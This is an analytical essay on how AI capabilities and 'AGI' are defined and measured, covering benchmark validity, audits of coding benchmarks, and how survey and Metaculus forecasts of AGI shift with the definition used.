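A laboratory that wants to measure how much a model speeds up its research must first decide what counts as research. If it counts lines of code, a model that writes long-winded programs will look helpful. If it counts published results, it will miss a failed experiment that saved six months of work. The laboratory has to choose a concept before it has any numbers, whereas people who argue that labels are empty assume that a system's properties are measured first and the labels are argued about afterwards.

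Even a simple ability involves choices like this. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, give a common score for how well a machine finds its way to a goal:

score = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trials. In trial i, Sᵢ is 1 if the machine arrives and 0 if it doesn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the machine took. A machine that always arrives, but by a route twice as long as necessary, scores 0.5. So does a machine that takes the shortest route half the time and fails to arrive the other half. Anyone sending a machine into a burning building to find survivors would strongly prefer one to the other. The formula is exact, but its designers still had to decide how much a detour should count against a machine's ability to navigate.

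### Letting the test define the ability

One way to avoid the problem is to define an ability as whatever the test measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces this idea to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before. Every known gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ones, and he began to wonder what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationism or operationalism.

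Bridgman's main example was length. People measure the distance to a goalpost with a metre stick, but they work out the distance to the moon from the time light takes to go there and back. He thought that, strictly speaking, these are two concepts and should have two names. He allowed scientists to keep one name if the methods gave the same result wherever both could be used, but only as a practical convenience.

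A strict operationist would say that GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games, in two different harnesses, measure two different abilities. Even Bridgman's concession wouldn't justify giving them a single name, since the results differ by 37 points where both methods apply. This caution makes test results much less useful. A company that buys a model wants to know how the model will do on next month's work, which no test contains. If "reasoning" means only a score on one set of questions, the company can't use that score to predict how the model will do on others. The psychologist B. F. Skinner objected that Bridgman's formula "cannot be taken literally", in a passage from *Cumulative Record* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation has posted online. Most philosophers and psychologists now consider operationism too extreme.

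Psychologists met the same difficulty with intelligence tests. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. People had learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence in this way. A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he asked readers to imagine a committee devising one-hour tests of all men's athletic ability for their whole careers. He thought many intelligence testers were claiming at least as much.

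Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, to last "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", though people often quote it as his final answer. He also wished psychologists had picked a more technical word. The US Army's tests had just put the average "mental age" of American adults at about fourteen, and people were calling themselves a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that the figure meant only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age, while skill and knowledge keep growing. By the same logic, he added, Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds in height. His definition was harmless among psychologists who remembered it, but the public took "intelligence" in its ordinary sense and misread the scores.

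The definition also depends on someone deciding which tests are intelligence tests. Early psychologists tried measuring reaction time and gave it up. They kept the scale that Alfred Binet devised for schoolchildren because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them. Psychologists therefore relied partly on teachers' rough idea of a bright child to choose the tests that were later supposed to define intelligence.

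### How to argue that a test measures something

The story about Binet's scale comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* is about what a tester should do when no single measurement is definitive. Cronbach and Meehl called an attribute that a test is supposed to reflect, such as anxiety or intelligence, a "construct". A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct, and a tester has to argue for this from several kinds of evidence.

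Some of the evidence concerns content, meaning whether the questions fairly sample everything the ability covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do arithmetic with large, awkward numbers, which is difficult for language models.

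Other evidence of what a test measures comes from the measurements it correlates with and, equally, from those it doesn't. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or how much students care about academic success. In their example, further studies find correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. Anxiety is the better explanation, because a test of academic ambition should have correlated with career aims.

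Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, and Cronbach and Meehl used this to estimate how much of a test's variation reflects the construct. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.4 with a test of arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowing arithmetic. Then at least 0.4² = 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the same test correlates 0.6 with success at an inventive practical problem, then very roughly 0.6² = 36% or more of the variation is relevant. So between 36% and 84% of the variation reflects creativity. Boring had read a correlation of 60% as meaning 60% intelligence, which is too high.

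Comparisons like these are harder to interpret for language models, because differences in size can make scores on quite different benchmarks correlate and produce a general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from tables of scores are often little more than measures of model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than a method that ignored measurement error. This master's thesis uses data from only one leaderboard, but the problem Kearns describes applies to anyone who defends a new benchmark by pointing out that it agrees with the old ones.

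Users care most about whether a test predicts anything outside itself. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

A test can also become more trustworthy than the judgements that first gave people reason to use it. People noticed that some things feel hotter than others long before they had thermometers. A column of mercury rose when things felt hotter, although it doesn't resemble a feeling of warmth, and different observers read the same value from it. It also revealed new regularities, such as that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, which a theory about the motion of tiny particles later explained. People now trust a thermometer over their own hands, and Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists were by then entitled to trust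 an IQ score of 135 over three teachers who complain that the child is stupid.

Measurement can begin before anyone has settled the concept, and it can improve the concept. But to measure temperature, people first needed a rough idea of hotness to check the mercury thermometer against. Tests of machine intelligence have produced many results, but nobody has yet found a theory that explains them the way the motion of particles explains heat.

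This also weakens the argument that labels are empty, which assumes that every relevant property has been measured. A score on a test called "reasoning" is a measured property, but the ability to reason isn't one until somebody has shown that the test measures it. Ruth and Colin, the two engineers who argued over whether a model was AGI, could agree on every score and still disagree about what the scores measure. That disagreement would be factual, because they would expect different results on new problems.

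### What 445 benchmarks had to say for themselves

Developers of AI benchmarks often leave this work undone. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing published between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 by using a language model to screen out irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts read the remaining articles, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark worked.

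| What the articles included | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

When articles defined what they measured, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only the questions that were easiest to obtain.

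Bean and colleagues examine one popular benchmark in more detail: GSM8K, a set of word problems in school mathematics that its creators described as useful for studying informal reasoning. They conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics, though models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Using the score as evidence of general logical reasoning requires a further argument. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on the claim its score is used to support.

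The review has limits. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many tests that companies and institutes publish themselves, including some in the argument over Astra. A benchmark can also be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, though a reader who sees only the score can't tell.

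### A careful benchmark that failed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about eighteen months as a standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug report or change request in one of twelve open-source projects. The model receives the report, along with the code from before anyone acted on it, and edits the code. Hidden tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else. The benchmark was vetted more carefully than most, as three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500.

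By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to find out whether the models or the problems were responsible. The audit covered 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

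In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool recognise a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem, so a model that does the job another way fails. In another 26, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. For example, a programmer on a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the problem describes only one. The last seven had other flaws.

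The 59.4% figure comes only from problems that OpenAI's model struggled with, where unfair tests were most likely, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now marks the benchmark as "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was much closer to the practical maximum than it looked.

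Some models did solve flawed problems, which was also suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` setting that the problem description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this setting in about version 4.1. To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce specific details of some problems or of the original programmers' fixes, and Google's model could do so when given only a problem's identification code.

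Unfair tests make a model's score too low and remembered answers make it too high, so correcting the score requires knowing how large each effect is for that model. The benchmark was still useful while models were weak, because these flaws are too small to explain a gap between 20% and 60%, though they could explain all of a gap between 75% and 81%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports two reviews of these problems. An automated review, with a human making the final decision, found 200 broken problems, and a team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the problems are sound, so the best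 model must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the total. Some of these may have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes.

### A profile instead of a verdict

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a framework that produces a profile of ten scores, each placing a system within the range of human performance. They try to avoid depending on any one benchmark, or on a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI.

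They begin with a list of ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the executive functions people use to plan and resist impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They then divide each faculty into smaller abilities. Memory, for example, includes remembering to buy milk at the shop.

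The next step is to find tasks for each faculty. A good task isolates one ability, so that a failure shows which ability is weak. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private and audited by an independent organisation, which might have kept SWE-bench Verified useful. They also want tasks in several formats, because a quirk of one format can help or hinder a system regardless of its ability. Isolating an ability is difficult, though. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. People who take the tests for comparison should at least have the same tools as the system, and each score should come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

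For most decisions, a profile of a system's capabilities is more useful than a verdict on whether it is "AGI". A hospital that wants to summarise patient records could accept a system with poor social cognition but not one with poor memory, and that label wouldn't help the hospital tell the two apart.

But the choice of the ten columns still depended on a concept of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues wanted the capabilities that matter for "general intelligence" and looked for them in research on humans. They list forgetting as an ability because it helps people store and retrieve what matters. They leave touch and smell for later because it is unclear how important these are for intelligence. Today's language models take in text directly, without seeing it, which no human can do, and under the framework they must understand it at least as well as a person reading the page. The framework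 has no column for sensing distance by laser, which some machines already do. A designer of warehouse robots would have started with a different list, and the same machine would have had a different profile.

Burnell and colleagues admit much of this. They expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines and that machines will have some that people lack. They also have a good defence, because people designed most jobs for people, so a list of human faculties may be the best guide to whether a machine can do them. Researchers could test how well the list predicts performance by checking whether a system with weak planning does worse on long projects. Burnell and colleagues say this work remains to be done. Until it is done, the case for the framework rests mainly on its content.

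### Moving the goalposts

If tests keep turning out to be flawed, sceptics can always find a reason to dismiss a machine's success. Critics accuse them of moving the goalposts by naming a harder test whenever a machine passes the one they set. The accusation is sometimes fair, but it covers two different things a sceptic might be doing.

Suppose Colin has said for years that a machine would be intelligent if it could repair real software, and a model then does very well on SWE-bench Verified. If Colin replies that intelligence also requires a sense of humour, he has changed what he means by the word. If he replies that the model memorised the repairs during training, he has kept his meaning but doubts the test. That second reply implies that the model will do much worse on faults that programmers reported last week, so if it does just as well on those, his objection fails. Cronbach and Meehl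 recommend a similar check for pupils who have had coaching. When coaching raises their scores, the test is still a good measure of intellectual ability only if their schoolwork improves too.

Chess is the classic example of a test that turned out to be a poor proxy for general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had supposed. He had little reason to conclude that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, because he had predicted that such a program would have abilities beyond chess.

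Scientists often revise a concept in response to new results, even when nobody has lost anything. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time. Four of the parts, all involving words or numbers, turn out to be related, so the psychologist decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a puzzle with wooden blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, proves closely related to the same four, and the psychologist has to change the concept again.

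Evidence alone can't always show which kind of change a sceptic is making. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the concept they were meant to measure. Any single retreat may therefore be reasonable. A long series of retreats is harder to justify, because a concept that fits every result has become too loose to predict anything. One warning sign is that a sceptic looks for flaws only in the tests that machines pass.

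Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse. OpenAI's engineers examined the problems on SWE-bench Verified that its model tended to fail, so they were likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find any that were too lenient. OpenAI partly made up for this by also looking for memorized answers, even though finding them would make its own models look worse. Both sides can guard against this bias by saying in advance what a result would show, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did with their list of ten tasks.

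### What the goal does to the research

The choice of concept affects which machines people build and how they judge them. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks help determine which improvements researchers consider useful and what they work on next. Nearly a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed concern reasoning. Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests for several other faculties, including attention, so a laboratory that improved its model's attention would have trouble proving it.

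A benchmark can also direct effort away from the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose a team can raise its score by five points with either a month's work on general reasoning or a week's work on the question format. A team with a deadline will probably work on the format. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. As Bean and colleagues explain, when many researchers try to improve on one popular benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit it, and they may not suit anything else. Benchmark results also affect safety, since OpenAI uses measurements of coding ability when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

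The word "agent", for an AI system that acts on its own, has caused similar confusion. According to Lassiter and Bent, OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasises the model directing its own process and tool use. A researcher who follows OpenAI's definition might count finished tasks, while one who follows Anthropic's might study how the model chooses its tools. Both could publish results about "agents" that can't be usefully compared.

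Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" does this kind of damage to the whole field. Sharing the term makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't. Its vagueness also encourages bad science, since a team can't properly test a claim about AGI without saying what would count against it. And it lets a team building something general put off hard decisions that a team building a tool for radiologists has to make, such as what the tool is for, who will use it and which errors matter most.

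Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that AGI looks like a purely technical goal but involves choices about what is worth doing and for whom. They say it may have become the leading goal more because of funding and publicity than because of its merits, and that it tends to exclude the people it will affect from the decision. They would prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

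People can work together towards something they can't define. "Curing cancer" is a vague goal, since cancer is many diseases and no single discovery will cure them all. The phrase has still helped to raise money and to bring together biologists, chemists and doctors who might otherwise never have met, and their experiments have precise aims. The term "AGI" did something similar for researchers in the early 2000s who wanted to build systems of broad ability when most of their colleagues worked on narrow ones. They never agreed on a definition, but several of the more precise tests of machine ability, including ARC Prize's games and the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, came from people who were trying to work out what the term should mean. If they had waited for a definition, they would have had much less evidence to base one on.

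This reply is convincing about how research begins, since the thermometer also started from a vague idea, but it is weaker as a defence of AGI as the goal of the whole field. Almost everyone wants fewer people to die of cancer, so a vague slogan about it hides little disagreement over what counts as success. People who say they want AGI may want to replace most human workers, understand the mind, or speed up medical research, and some of them would regard another group's success as a disaster. A laboratory can use the word to attract all of them, but it has to choose between their aims when it decides what to train its next model to do.

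## How far does a forecast move when the definition changes?

Rival definitions of AGI measure different things, as Aguilera Briones argues, so two people who give different dates for its arrival may be forecasting different events. They also differ in what they know and expect, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between their dates comes from the definition. A fairer comparison would give two random groups from the same population different descriptions of nearly the same event.

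### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has made this comparison several times since 2016 in its surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 others about full automation of labour, which exists when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

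The combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that for those 69 years machines could do every task in a surgeon's job for less money, but nobody could build a machine to do the whole job.

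Each person answered only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap between groups of this size, and Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

The next survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Both are earlier than before, but they are still 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey still can't fully explain why. The gap is more informative than either date, since the dates are a poor guide to what researchers think now. The answers were more than 18 months old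 on publication, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

### Possible explanations

Only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse in research funding might therefore have given later dates for full automation. This could explain some of the 69-year gap, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic for it to explain all of it.

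The full automation group also answered more questions before giving its forecast. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own field. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties they would overlook when asked about "every task", in which case the later date is the more considered one. It may instead have made them focus on the hardest case they could imagine. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

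Some respondents may have misread the questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have thought of physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" includes more than intellectual tasks, which makes it a very high bar. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people took full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

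*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), makes this mistake when it describes the survey's full automation question as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of the report, and the human researchers who checked the facts missed the error. A respondent hurrying through a long questionnaire could easily have made the same mistake.

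The exact year 2116 also depends partly on the method. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If one of them thought full automation had a 30% chance within 50 years, the shape of the curve determined when the probability would reach 50%. The finding that people expect full automation later is much more secure than the size of the gap in years.

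Half the researchers supplied probabilities for fixed years, and the other half supplied years for fixed probabilities. This changed the answers even when the definition stayed the same. People who supplied years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The difference is larger than the combined forecast's 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, when GPT-4 arrived.

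A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merges the task and occupation questions into a single estimate, partly because people have reported the earlier date far more widely than the later one. Merging makes sense if both groups of respondents had the same event in mind and the wording only added noise, but if they had different events in mind, the merged date forecasts neither. It seems safer to report both dates, because a reader who sees only 2047 will not suspect that asking about nearly the same thing in different words produced 2116.

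### Two checklists on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus lists tests instead of using phrases like "every task". Its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, require one system to meet four conditions. In a copy of the site's question list from late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

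| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with determined judges, who may send text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a test covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
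| Exam-style problems | Beat three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

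The second list has a stricter conversation test than the first, and it also tests different skills, replacing a video game with a robotics task and school mathematics with programming. A company could build a system that excels at mathematics and programming without bringing the second date any closer if the robot still couldn't handle the screws. Much of the four-year gap may therefore reflect expectations about robotics, though Metaculus doesn't ask its users which item they expect AI to achieve last.

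If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a single system can first do each item, having kept the earlier ones, the question can't resolve before

max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

and it may resolve later, if nobody runs the tests promptly. Progress on any item except the slowest makes no difference.

The SAT condition shows how a question can stay open after machines have the ability it was written to detect. The limit of ten exams was a sensible way to stop a system from memorising the answers, but developers now train large models on so much internet text that a model has probably seen far more than ten. It could answer every question on a new paper and still break the rule. To meet the condition, a developer might have to filter out the exams and train another model, at great expense, to prove an ability that few people doubt. The Loebner contest has also ended, so someone would have to organise a substitute.

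Metaculus also accepts a credible statement from a developer that its system meets the conditions, which reduces the need for public tests. But a developer couldn't honestly say that its model had seen fewer than ten exams if it had seen hundreds. The published date doesn't show whether forecasters are predicting when machines will gain an ability, when somebody will bother to demonstrate it, or how generously the site's moderators will interpret an old rule.

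### A demanding standard and a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest date for AGI of any major 2026 survey. In April and May, the institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

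The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than asking directly when it would exist. It also asked in what year the panel would agree, if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of prediction, also answered 80%, but gave 2047 as the year.

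The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, though people often quote it as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chance 60% by then. On a straight line between the two dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. Removing the condition therefore moves the date by seven or eight years without any change in the experts' opinions, although this estimate is rough because the medians may belong to different experts.

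The institute's definition also excludes systems that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes solution. A forecaster also has to predict how quickly a few hundred people will agree about a word. A footnote to the same article describes the institute's standard differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

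AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical work, and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person. The institute's definition excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. AI Impacts' event is harder on all these points, yet its respondents put it at 2042, eight years before the forecast for the institute's event. The institute's definition does compare the machine with a more skilled person and require a vote, but these conditions seem unlikely to outweigh the others. Differences between the respondents, or in how the two organisations asked, probably matter more here than the definitions.

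Under a loose enough definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed. The sample is small, but a definition that requires "a wide range" of tasks is easier to satisfy than one that requires "every occupation".

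### Thresholds and rates

Suppose that capability rises steadily along one scale at r points a year, and that two definitions of AGI put the threshold at a and b. If the best system now scores c, it will reach the first threshold in (a − c)/r years and the second in (b − c)/r years. The difference between the dates is

(b − a) / r

The difference between two forecast dates depends only on how far apart the thresholds are and how fast systems improve, because the current score cancels out. If two people place AGI 15 points apart on an index that rises 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, their dates differ by one year. If the index rises only 8 points a year, their dates differ by almost two years.

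This makes it harder to treat the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey as a difference between two thresholds. At 15 points a year, the Epoch index would rise 1,035 points in 69 years, while it rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The difference between the survey's two descriptions is surely not 25 times the difference between those two models.

People can also agree on the threshold and disagree about the rate of progress. Suppose Ruth and Colin both put AGI 60 points above today's best system, but Ruth expects progress of 15 points a year and Colin expects 8. Ruth will forecast AGI in four years and Colin in seven and a half. Their forecasts differ by three and a half years even though they share a definition, whereas a 15-point change in the definition would move either forecast by less than two years. Sarma and colleagues think that definitions explain some of the disagreement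 over AGI among real forecasters, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

The simple formula fails when the last requirements improve slowly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI does text-based tasks from real jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that gain of about 8 points a year continued in a straight line, the success rate would pass 100% before 2030. Mertens and colleagues instead expect 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, if recent trends persist.

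The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, have no such ceiling. A rise from 60% to 70% takes the odds from 1.5 to about 2.3, or up by roughly 42% a year. At that rate, models would go from 70% to 79% in about 16 months, but they would need almost seven years to gain the same nine points from 90% to 99%, because the odds would have to rise from 9 to 99. Two definitions that differ only in whether they demand 90% or 99% reliability could therefore be met years apart, even if the underlying progress didn't slow.

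The formula also assumes that both thresholds lie on one scale, so it can't convert a model-car task into points on a mathematics test. If systems that meet the lower threshold speed up AI research, r will rise between the two dates and bring them closer together.

### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The vagueness of the destination hardly matters from far away, but it matters more as the driver gets close. A driver leaving New York, nearly 3,000 miles away, can head west without deciding between San Francisco and San Jose, which are about 50 miles apart, but has to choose an exit after reaching the suburbs.

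The gap between two definitions matters more as the index approaches their thresholds. If the thresholds are 15 points apart and the index rises 15 points a year, it reaches them one year apart. The waits are ten and eleven years when the lower threshold is 150 points away, and almost any plan for the first would do for the second, but they are one and two years when it is 15 points away. In July 2026 the two Metaculus dates were about two and six years away, so a person who picked the wrong question could be wrong about the wait by a factor of three.

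This helps explain why the argument grew so heated with Astra. In 2016, switching from one definition of AGI to another would have changed few people's plans. By September 2026, some people thought AGI had arrived and others thought it was still years away.

The comparison between definitions of AGI and travel destinations works only if the destinations are close together. If one passenger wants to go to San Francisco and another to Honolulu, they should settle it before leaving New York, because they can't drive to Honolulu. Some definitions of AGI may differ this much. A system that does all office work may need different research from one that can also do plumbing and surgery. A teenager choosing a trade would want to know which system a forecast was about, however distant the date.

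Sarma and colleagues report that AGI forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions and methods, even though the dates themselves differ enormously. Someone who only wants to know whether experts expect AGI sooner than they used to can get the same answer from most of these forecasts.

### Asking about something narrower

Forecasters could avoid much of this trouble by asking about particular abilities instead of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert thought a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Since everyone had the same definition, these differences are more likely to reflect real disagreement about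 how fast AI is improving.

Errors in forecasts on narrow questions can also show up quickly, unlike errors in a forecast of AGI in 2050. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes short of the median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

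Grace and colleagues also asked about narrow tasks, and those forecasts changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 identical tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by 13 years and the date for full automation by 48. The tasks were already expected sooner, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have revised their general expectations far more than their opinions about particular tasks, so answers to the broad questions may partly reflect the mood of the field.

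Steady forecasts can still be wrong. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of them, that forecast was more than two decades too late.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander splits the question into two estimates, though he doesn't break it down into individual tests. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing at least half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. A critic who thinks companies are slow to change can dispute the second estimate and still accept the first. AI Impacts' respondents could not separate capability from adoption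 in their answers, which may be one reason the full automation date is hard to interpret.

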